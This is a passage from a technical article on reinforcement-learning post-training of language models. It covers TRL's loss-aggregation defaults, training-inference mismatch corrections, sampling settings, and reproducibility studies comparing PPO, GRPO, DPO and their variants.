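The two versions agree if the batch contains only one question. If it contains two, and the responses to one total 800 tokens and the responses to the other 3,200, DAPO's formula gives each question half the weight, while TRL's version gives them 0.2 and 0.8. TRL's version therefore gives more weight to questions with longer responses. These are often the harder questions, so the choice of divisor affects the balance between easy and hard questions as well as between short and long responses.

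matdou noticed that TRL's code didn't match the paper and proposed a correction in March 2026. The proposal describes the paper's rule as averaging within each prompt and then across prompts, which is close to the formula. But the proposed code averages within each response, following the code for TRL's "grpo" option. If the developers accepted it, "dapo" and "grpo" would use the same aggregation rule, and TRL would have replaced one departure from the DAPO paper with a larger one.

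A correct version would add up the token losses for all the responses to a question, divide by their combined length, and then average over questions. TRL's "bnpo" option would do this if every micro-batch contained exactly one complete group.

### How the default changed in TRL

TRL's class for this method has been called `GRPOTrainer` throughout, but its default loss has changed at least twice.

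One copy of the GRPO page in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the per-response mean, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The page also explains how to make several updates on one batch of rollouts, a feature added in version 0.16.0. But Safety's copy of the release notes for that version lists "Fix loss normalization" for GRPO, and a change to the logged KL so that it uses "global normalization" to match the loss. The code had probably moved to an average over tokens while the documentation still showed the old formula.

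By April 2025, TRL's development version had a `loss_type` setting with "bnpo" as the default. Hugging Face wrote at the time that TRL didn't divide by response length because of the bias that Liu and colleagues had found, but with one response per device, the default did divide by response length. By version 0.22.1, the default was "dapo", according to Hugging Face's documentation for that version, and it was still "dapo" in June 2026.

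| TRL version | Default aggregation | Default reward scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.16.0 (probably) | mean within each response | by group |
| Development version, April 2025 | mean over tokens in each micro-batch ("bnpo") | by group |
| 0.22.1 | mean over tokens in the accumulated batch ("dapo") | by group |
| June 2026 | mean over tokens in the accumulated batch ("dapo") | by group |

The default KL coefficient also fell from 0.04 to 0 between April 2025 and version 0.22.1. After an upgrade, an unedited script that relied on the defaults could therefore train with a different aggregation rule and without a KL penalty. Comparing models trained before and after the upgrade would not isolate the effect of either change.

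To reproduce *DeepSeekMath* in the current version, a user has to select the original aggregation by setting `loss_type` to "grpo", as Hugging Face's suggested configuration for the paper does. By default, the GRPO trainer uses DAPO's token weighting with GRPO's reward scaling, a combination that neither *DeepSeekMath* nor Dr. GRPO describes.

### Defaults in other libraries

Other libraries have made different choices. In its 2025 releases, verl averaged over tokens by default, with the setting "token-mean". According to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, NeMo RL takes its defaults from `grpo_math_1B.yaml` unless the user names another configuration file, and in 2025 that file also selected the all-token mean. ms-swift, a fine-tuning library from the ModelScope project, defaulted to the per-response mean.

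| Library | Default aggregation | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, June 2026 | all-token mean | `loss_type`: "dapo" |
| verl, 2025 | all-token mean | `loss_agg_mode`: "token-mean" |
| NeMo RL, 2025 | all-token mean | `token_level_loss`: true |
| ms-swift, 2025 | per-response mean | `loss_type`: "grpo" |

Two runs with the same option name may still combine token losses differently. Swift's *Loss Types* lists options called "bnpo", "dapo" and "dr_grpo", as TRL does. Its formula for "dapo" divides the token losses on one GPU by the number of tokens on all GPUs. If the software then averaged the gradients across eight GPUs, as is common, the result would be eight times too small, unless the code corrects for this as TRL does. It is also unclear from the formula whether the token count covers every micro-batch in an accumulated batch or only the current one. In the second case, on a single GPU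 with one response per micro-batch, "dapo" in ms-swift would again be the per-response mean.

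## Where training responses come from and how they are sampled

All the losses described so far take a finished response as input. In DPO, that response usually comes from a dataset that someone else published. In PPO and GRPO, the policy generates it, using software that the papers barely discuss.

### Pairs written by other models

The DPO derivation does not depend on who or what wrote the responses. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the dataset has unlimited pairs covering every possible response, the loss has the same minimum whatever mix of sources the responses came from. But a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the loss leaves the policy largely unconstrained on the rest.

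Suppose a policy answers a prompt with text C 98% of the time, and with A or B 1% of the time each. The dataset contains only A and B, and its labellers preferred A. Training might cut A to 0.1% and B to 0.01%, and raise C to 99.89%. A is now ten times as likely as B, so h rises from 0 to log 10, or 2.3, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. The model still nearly always writes C, although no labeller has compared C with any other response.

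On-policy pairs are sampled from the policy being trained, so they compare texts that the model itself writes. Rafailov and colleagues came close to this in their sentiment experiment by sampling pairs from their own SFT model. For dialogue, they used an Anthropic dataset whose responses came from an unidentified model, so they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses. UltraFeedback is further from the DPO paper's recommended set-up, since its answers come from many models and no single reference model could have generated them. Hugging Face's configuration for reproducing the paper sets the loss, batch size, learning rate and β, but leaves the user to choose where the pairs come from.

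### Methods that lose their sampling step

Some methods consist mostly of a way to produce training pairs, so a library that implements only their loss omits much of the method. For example, TRL leaves users to write the regeneration loop for Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. In each round, the loop pairs chains of reasoning that reach the right answer with chains that don't. Without new rounds, the pairs increasingly contain mistakes that the model no longer makes. Users who write the loop should also specify the reference model for each round, since TRL otherwise defaults to the previous round's model.

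RSO, which selects its pairs by statistical rejection sampling, loses its filter in the same way. DPO's optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. That policy can't be sampled directly, so RSO samples from the reference model and keeps each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. At β = 0.5, a response that scores 0.5 below the best has a 37% chance of being kept. TRL supplies RSO's hinge loss, but the filter in Hugging Face's example is a placeholder that keeps rows where `rso_keep` is true, and the user has to compute those values beforehand. Someone who skips the filter trains with an ordinary hinge loss on pairs that haven't been through rejection sampling.

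SPPO is a self-play method, but the configuration for it sets only a loss, β, a batch size and a learning rate, and includes no self-play. Hugging Face gives no warning like the one for Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, so the omission is easier to miss.

#### Fresh and stale responses

In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) compared fresh responses with stale ones, though they used a simple policy gradient rather than DPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The sampling model stayed fixed in the offline runs and received the policy's new weights after every step in the online runs. They also slightly perturbed the sampling model's weights to study numerical errors.

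Offline training was stable only when right answers earned 1 and wrong ones earned 0, so that no response had a negative weight. In online training, the same rewards were the least stable of the three kinds tested, and rewards centred on the group's mean were the most stable. The stability of a reward scheme can therefore depend on whether the responses are freshly sampled.

DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, so it has more in common with the offline runs that failed. A log-probability has no lower limit, and training on a fixed dataset keeps reusing the same rejected responses however unlikely they become, whereas in online training the model soon stops generating them. DPO should still be less fragile than the policy gradient, because its sigmoid shrinks the updates as h grows. A direct test for DPO would keep the prompts, the labeller and the number of pairs the same and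 change only the source of the responses.

GRPO with two rollouts per question comes close to DPO on pairs sampled from the current model. According to Hugging Face's summary of *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, two-rollout GRPO matched sixteen-rollout GRPO with much less compute. However, GRPO's rollouts often come from an older version of the model than they appear to.

### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

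Generating text is slow, so most training systems use a fast inference engine for it, such as vLLM or SGLang. A separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. The two engines load the same weights, so their probabilities for each token should match, but in practice they differ.

The main reason is that computers round after each operation, and the engines may add the same numbers in a different order. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The effect can be worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can select a different sub-network and change the result considerably.

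Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in August 2025, when they reported tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. Gaps that large are rare. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a run with Qwen3-1.7B in which the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could come close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one sentence generated by Qwen3-8B, vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

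The clipped objective looks like this with both engines marked:

```
average over y sampled from π_infer(θ_old) of:
    min( ρ_t·A,  clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

ρ_t = π_train(y_t; θ) / π_train(y_t; θ_old)
```

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ_old for the weights that produced the rollouts. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has a single old policy, which both samples the rollouts and supplies the denominator of ρ. The code has two. Before the first update θ equals θ_old, so every ρ_t is 1 and training looks perfectly on-policy, even though the rollouts came from a different distribution. The missing quantity is the mismatch ratio:

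```
m_t = π_train(y_t; θ_old) / π_infer(y_t; θ_old)
```

verl's developers keep these roles apart by distinguishing three policies: one that generated the data, one that anchors the clipping, and the one in training.

#### How a small error grows

Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. With truly on-policy samples, the average gradient is zero. But suppose the training engine gives some token a probability of 0.90 and the inference engine gives it 0.92. The average gradient on the token's logit is then 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, so the update raises its probability. When the inference engine receives the new weights, it may again give the token a slightly higher probability than the training engine does, in which case the next update raises the probability further.

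Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive after a promising start to a response and negative after a mistake. Drift also explains why supervised fine-tuning works with text from a completely different model, while rounding errors can make reinforcement learning fail because its target changes with the policy instead of staying fixed.

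### Truncated and masked importance sampling

The standard correction is to multiply each token's gradient by m. If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the inference engine 0.2, the token turns up a third as often as it should and gets a weight of 3. Occasionally m is enormous, which makes the gradient very noisy, so most methods limit it to some constant C:

```
truncated importance sampling (TIS):   min(m, C)
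masked importance sampling (MIS):      m if m ≤ C, otherwise 0
```

With C = 2, TIS gives the token in the example a weight of 2, and MIS drops it.

TRL applies TIS by default whenever vLLM generates the rollouts. Hugging Face notes that TRL's version adds a lower bound to the original method, inspired by IcePop. But IcePop discards tokens whose ratio falls below its lower bound, while TRL raises their weight to the bound. If the bound is 0.5 and a token's ratio m is 0.1, the token gets a weight of 0 under IcePop and 0.5 in TRL, five times the exact value.

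Raising small weights may be harmful. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that ratios above 1 caused 99.96% of the variance of m in one trained model, so a lower bound would remove almost no noise. When they added a lower bound to their own method, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 34.8% to 6.0%. Their bound was stricter than a constant 0.5, since it rose towards 1 for confident tokens, and they tried it on only one model. Still, a TRL user has little reason to set a lower bound for truncation, and Hugging Face's suggested TIS configuration doesn't set one.

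A fixed upper bound on m also acts mostly on uncertain tokens. If the engines' log-odds for a token differ by 1, m is 1.86 when the training engine gives the token a probability of 0.5, but only 1.02 when it gives 0.99. Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), in which the bound tightens as confidence rises. With their default setting, the bound is 2.15 for the token at 0.5 and about 1.02 for the token at 0.99.

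#### Correcting tokens or whole responses

The ratio can apply to each token separately or to the whole response, as the product of its tokens' ratios. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the two versions are unbiased for different quantities. A token-level ratio corrects for how the inference engine chose the next token, but not for how it wrote the preceding text. A sequence-level ratio corrects for both but is much noisier. If m is 1.002 for each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 7.4, so a cap of 2 would affect the whole response even though each token's ratio is close to 1. Li and Liu (2025) describe this as a trade-off between bias, which pushes training towards the wrong solution, and variance, which can halt it.

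Two TRL settings mention sequences but do different things. `vllm_importance_sampling_mode` determines how the code corrects for the mismatch between the two engines. Setting `importance_sampling_level` to "sequence" changes ρ, the ratio used for clipping, and turns GRPO into GSPO. You can't tell from that value how the run handled the mismatch.

### Training runs that failed

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a post by a ByteDance team, described four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools over several turns. Rewards rose for a while, then the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. Some runs made only one update per batch of rollouts, so the policy drifting away from its old rollouts can't have been the cause. This suggested that the engines were the cause, but didn't prove it. The team has since published a revised version of the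 post with narrower claims.

Stronger evidence comes from VeXact, the inference engine built for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*. It reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly, so m is always 1. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on ordinary vLLM rollouts began to deteriorate after step 280, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The same training with VeXact reached a score of 0.534.

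The experiments also compared two ways of getting the old probabilities in GRPO. The trainer can recompute them, as in the formula above, or use the ones the inference engine returned while sampling. The second choice is closer to the usual definition of ρ.

| Rollouts and old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputed by the trainer | fell from 0.87 to about 0.40, partly recovered, then collapsed to near 0 |
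| vLLM, as reported by vLLM | fell to about 0.4 without collapsing |

Using the reported probabilities was not enough, because the gradient still came from the training engine. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3% of tokens with vLLM and none with VeXact changed probability in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage.

Recomputation also hides the problem. The estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. An auditor with only that curve would conclude that the policy was barely moving. The mismatch ratio is better to log. Swift's *training inference mismatch* documents an ms-swift setting that records such measures without applying any correction. One of them is the effective sample size, which shows how unevenly the weights are spread.

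#### Is number precision the root cause?

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit number format in which most models train. BF16 covers a wide range of values but represents them coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in the older FP16 format. In their measurements, switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

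The main test uses 1,460 mathematics questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should get close to 100% on them. In BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in another library, Oat, before collapsing. GRPO with token-level TIS reached 82% and 88%, then also collapsed. Sequence-level MIS stayed stable and reached 95%, but learned slowly. In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

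Qi and colleagues also point out that reweighting leaves a second problem unsolved, because it optimises the model as the training engine computes it, while users get the model as the inference engine computes it. They estimate that reweighting adds about 25% to the compute needed for training when the trainer has to recompute probabilities.

Yu and colleagues' results are much less favourable to FP16. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level mathematics with three random seeds each. The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) on five benchmarks.

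| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Token-level TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Sequence-level TIS | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Sequence-level MIS | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| IcePop (token-level masking) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS (token-level) | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

FP16 gained at most 0.27 points over no correction, within the variation between seeds. One likely reason is that higher precision doesn't ensure that the two engines pick the same sub-networks. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qi and colleagues saw FP16 help a mixture-of-experts model too. The tasks also differ. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained until weak methods broke down, while Yu and colleagues' uncorrected runs still finished above the untrained models. FP16 may do more to prevent collapse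 than to improve a run that would have stayed stable.

The table also makes it hard to claim that sequence-level correction is better in general. Qi and colleagues compared token-level truncation with sequence-level masking, so they changed both the level and the type of correction. When Yu and colleagues changed only the level of truncation, the differences were under one point and neither level was consistently better. In the VeXact experiments, the run closest to the one without mismatch combined truncation of individual tokens with rejection of whole responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large.

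The trainer and generator also have to use the same numerical precision. TRL's asynchronous GRPO trainer, like *DPO Trainer*, defaults to 32-bit. *Defeating the trainer-generator*, a post by Hugging Face researchers, describes a test of the GRPO trainer in which the reward was the negative of the response's length. Any working algorithm should produce short responses within a few steps, but the run did not converge at the default precision. If the generator was using BF16, the trainer's higher precision would have increased the mismatch between the two engines.

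#### Severity and duration

Reports differ on how dangerous the mismatch is, perhaps largely because their runs differ in length. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with rollouts from an 8-bit copy. The run was stable without any correction and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also stored the copy's attention cache in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while a run with TIS stayed stable at 51%. They suspect that milder mismatch does the same damage more slowly, and they used severe mismatch as a stand-in for very long runs, which they didn't have the resources for. That is plausible, but their experiments don't establish how long milder mismatch would take to do this damage.

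The mismatch can also change during training. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before each collapse, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that smaller updates suppress it. A run can therefore pass a check at the first step and still fail later.

PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves from its old version, but it doesn't correct for rounding errors in the sampler. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, PPO and DAPO worked with rollouts from a sampler updated only every 64 steps, but training collapsed when the sampler used 8-bit numbers.

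DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a rule that drops a response from the loss if it has a negative advantage and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. *CARM* (2026) tests the restriction to negative advantages on Qwen3.5-9B. The model scored 75.6% on three years of AIME problems when the rule applied regardless of advantage, and 60.3% when it applied only to responses with negative advantages. The test used CARM's own measure of drift, so it doesn't evaluate DeepSeek's complete rule. TRL users have to choose the drift threshold themselves because the DeepSeek report doesn't give one.

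### Temperature and top-p

Rounding is an accident of engineering, but a programmer can create a larger mismatch with one sampling setting. Temperature divides the logits before the code turns them into probabilities, and values below 1 favour likely tokens. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, and the code samples at temperature 0.7 but scores the result at temperature 1:

| | First token | Second token |
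|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| Probability when scoring, temperature 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Ratio before any update | 0.931 | 2.195 |

If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities at temperature 1, ρ is still 1, so it doesn't reveal the fault. The drift on the first logit is 0.946 − 0.881 = 0.065, several times larger than in the rounding example. When the expected advantage is positive, training makes the likely token even more likely, and sampling at 0.7 then sharpens the distribution again.

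If the code uses the true sampling probabilities as the denominator, PPO's clipping applies directly to the ratios in the table. With ε = 0.2, the second token starts far above the upper limit of 1.2. Clipping removes its gradient when it leads to a good result, but lets the gradient through at more than twice the normal size when the result is bad. Until the trainer's probability for this token falls to about 0.065, training can lower that probability but not raise it. A researcher could easily mistake the resulting loss of variety for a property of GRPO.

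Sequence-level masking is even more sensitive. Across 100 such choices, a typical response has a ratio of about 0.09, so with the bounds of 0.5 and 2 in Hugging Face's masking example, the code would discard most responses.

The fix is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature when scoring as well. In any version of TRL or verl, the function that turns logits into log-probabilities shows whether this is done. Stored probabilities may also be unadjusted. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM's newer engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, and wrote a patch to make it do so. Without such a patch, code that used vLLM's reported values could compute a mismatch ratio close to 1 even though the temperatures differed.

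Top-p sampling causes a mismatch that reweighting cannot correct. It keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 leaves only the first token. The second never appears in a rollout, so there is nothing to reweight, although the trainer still gives it a probability of 0.119. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The trainer can exclude the same tokens when it computes probabilities, or the sampler can run at temperature 1 with top-p at 1 and no limit on the number of candidate tokens.

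Published settings don't always follow the second option. For *Tricks or Traps?*, Hugging Face lists a temperature of 0.99, a top-p of 0.99 and a limit of 100 candidate tokens. These are mild values, but anyone copying them needs to know whether the trainer applies the same limits.

### What a run labelled DAPO may lack

After sampling, the code still selects which responses to train on. DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces questions whose answers all received the same score, so that the batch stays full. Without this step, the batch shrinks as the model improves. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will be correct about 19% of the time. At 99% accuracy, this rises to about 85%.

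A group whose responses all get the same reward adds nothing to the policy gradient, but its tokens still count in an all-token mean. If three quarters of the tokens in a batch belong to such groups, the gradient is a quarter of the size it would be with a full batch of useful questions, and it comes from far fewer questions. AdamW can compensate for the smaller size but not for the extra noise. TRL can't do dynamic sampling, but it logs the share of responses in these groups as `frac_reward_zero_std`, so an auditor can estimate how much training signal a run lost.

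That metric can understate the loss when the run also uses DAPO's length penalty. In the suggested configuration, the penalty grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. Suppose all 16 responses are correct and one has 18,432 tokens. The penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.5, so the rewards in the group are no longer identical. After GRPO's scaling, the long response has an advantage of about −3.9, and the group trains the model only to write shorter responses. A filter based only on correctness would have discarded this group.

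DAPO's other filter, which TRL does support, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. A response that hits the length limit usually gets no reward, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Because it has the maximum length, it also gets the most weight under DAPO's mean over all tokens. If 14 responses have 5,000 tokens each and two stop at the limit of 20,480, those two contain 37% of the tokens. Without the filter, they would account for the same share of the update's weight, even though their low scores may reflect only the cut-off.

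Hugging Face's configuration for DAPO sets this mask, the wider upper clipping bound and the length penalty separately from the loss. A run that sets only `loss_type` to "dapo" therefore has DAPO's token weighting but may have nothing else from the method. Since "dapo" is now TRL's default loss, this is true of many runs whose users never chose DAPO. Even the full configuration lacks dynamic sampling. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which trains on only the 20% of tokens where the model's predictions are least certain, used DAPO with dynamic sampling for its main results. Hugging Face offers settings to replicate those results, but the settings can't provide dynamic sampling.

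## How much implementation differences change published results

All the differences described so far can change an update. It is harder to find out whether they explain the gains papers report for new algorithms, because two published methods usually differ in code, data and tuning as well as in their objectives. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary the objective and the surrounding code separately.

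### PPO's advantage over its predecessor

PPO was a successor to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Both algorithms are designed to keep each new policy close to the last one. TRPO limits the KL divergence between them directly, whereas PPO clips the importance ratio. PPO achieved higher rewards on standard benchmarks, and researchers generally attributed the improvement to clipping.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined OpenAI's code for PPO and found nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, lowers the learning rate during training and uses a special method to set the initial weights. They tested these three and a fourth addition in all 16 combinations, with five random seeds for each, and found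 that each of the three had a significant effect on reward.

They then ran both algorithms with and without the additions on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

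Comparing the usual code for each algorithm means comparing the first row with the last. In that comparison, PPO leads TRPO by 470 points on Hopper, but by only 47 when TRPO has the additions too. With the same change, PPO's lead on Walker2d falls from 501 to 242, and on Humanoid it goes from 220 points ahead to 224 behind.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the core algorithm has no significant effect once the additions are held fixed. But the choice of algorithm does matter on the Humanoid task, where PPO is clearly ahead without the additions and TRPO is clearly ahead with them. The confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. TRPO may have had an advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of additions and gave it an extra schedule for its KL limit, while PPO kept OpenAI's standard set.

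PPO without clipping, combined with the best additions found in a search, beat clipped PPO without additions on all three tasks. It roughly matched PPO with both clipping and additions on Humanoid but scored about 425 points lower on Walker2d.

Clipping doesn't reliably limit the policy's movement either. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the optimiser alone determines how far the policy moves. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded 1+ε. The KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. With the additions it peaked halfway through training and then fell, but it kept rising without them.

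These agents used networks with two layers of 64 units, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to language models. The two-by-two design can still be used to study language models, but few studies have done so.

### A sign error that produced fluent text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a much simpler fault in an early RLHF project. While training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, the team reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

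Flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, they explain, but the second flip prevented this. Their account makes sense if the reward already included the penalty:

```
intended:                      r − β·log(π/π_ref)
whole reward negated:         −r + β·log(π/π_ref)
penalty's sign flipped too:   −r − β·log(π/π_ref)
```

The second line rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language, which leads to gibberish. In the third line, the penalty works as intended and only the score is reversed, so the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(−r/β). This favours fluent text with the lowest scores.

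The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished.

This is a single anecdote, and we know about it partly because the output was shocking. A sign error that made answers slightly longer might never have been found. The case also shows how little a paper's equation can help explain a model's behaviour. The equation and the labellers' instructions were both right, but because of the bug, the rule against explicit text trained the model to write it.

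### Reproducing OpenAI's summarisation models

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 summarisation finding that larger models give better results at every stage. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each. They used a learning rate of 3e-6 throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a learning rate separately at each stage.

The reproduction largely succeeded. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The reward models also improved with size:

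| Size of reward model | Accuracy on held-out human preferences | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The published equations treat the reward as one number for a prompt and a summary, but the reward model produces a score after every token, and only the score at the end-of-sequence token is trained to be meaningful. In one example that Huang and colleagues print, that score is 0.65, while the scores shown for the other tokens range from −7.04 to 0.24. A programmer could implement the published objective correctly but read the score from the wrong position and train on noise. Huang and colleagues settled questions like this by reading OpenAI's code and, in some cases, by working backwards from the released model's behaviour.

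Their list has 25 details but doesn't rank them by importance. Reward whitening is the only PPO detail they tested with a full comparison, running PPO with and without it. Summaries from the model trained with whitening were preferred less often, but the gap largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length, so whitening seems to affect length more than quality.

Most of the other details are justified by reasoning about their mechanism. For example, dropout would move PPO's importance ratios away from 1 before any update. This is a good reason to turn it off, but it doesn't establish how many points a run would lose by leaving it on. The reproduction shows that the 25 details together are enough to get the result, but some of them may be unnecessary.

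### Preference losses with equal tuning

DPO and its relatives are easier to compare fairly because they can share a dataset and a starting model. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight of them, reporting each method's best result after trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. Several of these researchers had developed TR-DPO.

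Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, had to be changed first because their published forms combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and have no β. Trained as published on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning the model first and then training with only ORPO's preference term raised the score to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. Keeping the supervised term after fine-tuning gave a score of 13.4. The 8.6-point gap between published ORPO and DPO therefore came from the training stages around the preference term.

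Adding β and tuning it helped further, raising ORPO's win rate on summarisation by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. After tuning, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT had 87.2%.

Some differences remained on harder tasks. These are the Arena-Hard scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 2 points either way:

| Pairwise method | Score | Pointwise method | Score |
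|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss pushes each score up or down separately. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B, though not clearly with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The type of loss therefore seems to matter, but the intervals for SimPO and DPO overlap, so the evidence doesn't show which of the two is better.

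In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) put 51 algorithms into one codebase, so that two offline runs differ only in the loss. In the main test, Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each of 20 preference losses, with five seeds per loss, and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. No loss was significantly better than DPO after correction for 19 comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

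That is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because the DPO runs varied so much that ORPO missed the threshold despite scoring 4.1 points above DPO. Li's summary that the loss function accounts for about one point is therefore stronger than the test supports.

The settings may also explain the SimPO result. Li used β = 0.1 for all methods, which is a fair comparison only if β means the same thing in each loss, and set the SimPO margin to 0.5. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the chosen response's average must exceed the rejected response's by 5 to reach that margin, and the loss treats almost every pair as badly ranked.

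With the same settings, however, SimPO scored highest among the offline methods at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Li attributes this reversal to model size. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing a bug that had made different seeds give identical results, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

The source of the responses seemed to matter more. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO that sampled responses during training scored 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO, and both scores varied by well under a point between seeds. On the harder MATH benchmark, though, the best and worst of five methods were only 0.54 points apart.

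### Testing the components of GRPO

Papers on GRPO and its variants often recommend opposite choices for the same component. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices one at a time in a single library, ROLL. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and training questions at three levels of difficulty.

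Many of the results depended on the starting model. Averaging the loss over tokens worked better for the base models, whereas averaging within each response usually worked better for the instruction-tuned ones. DAPO's higher clipping bound helped the instruction-tuned models but did little for the base models and sometimes hurt them. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards destabilised training on easy questions, where nearly all rewards were the same, and made little difference on hard ones. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss helped when responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, but helped much less when the limit was 20,000.

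The researchers then combined token averaging with a group mean and a batch-wide standard deviation, and called the method Lite PPO. It beat GRPO and DAPO on the base models. This result may not hold for instruction-tuned models, because DAPO includes the higher clipping bound, which the researchers had already found unhelpful for base models.

It's hard to judge how large the differences are. The results are mostly smoothed curves, with shaded bands that show how much a run fluctuates, not how much results vary between seeds. The published configuration lists one seed. Training improved the instruction-tuned models by only about 2%, which leaves little room to rank the tricks on those models.

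#### Speed and ceiling

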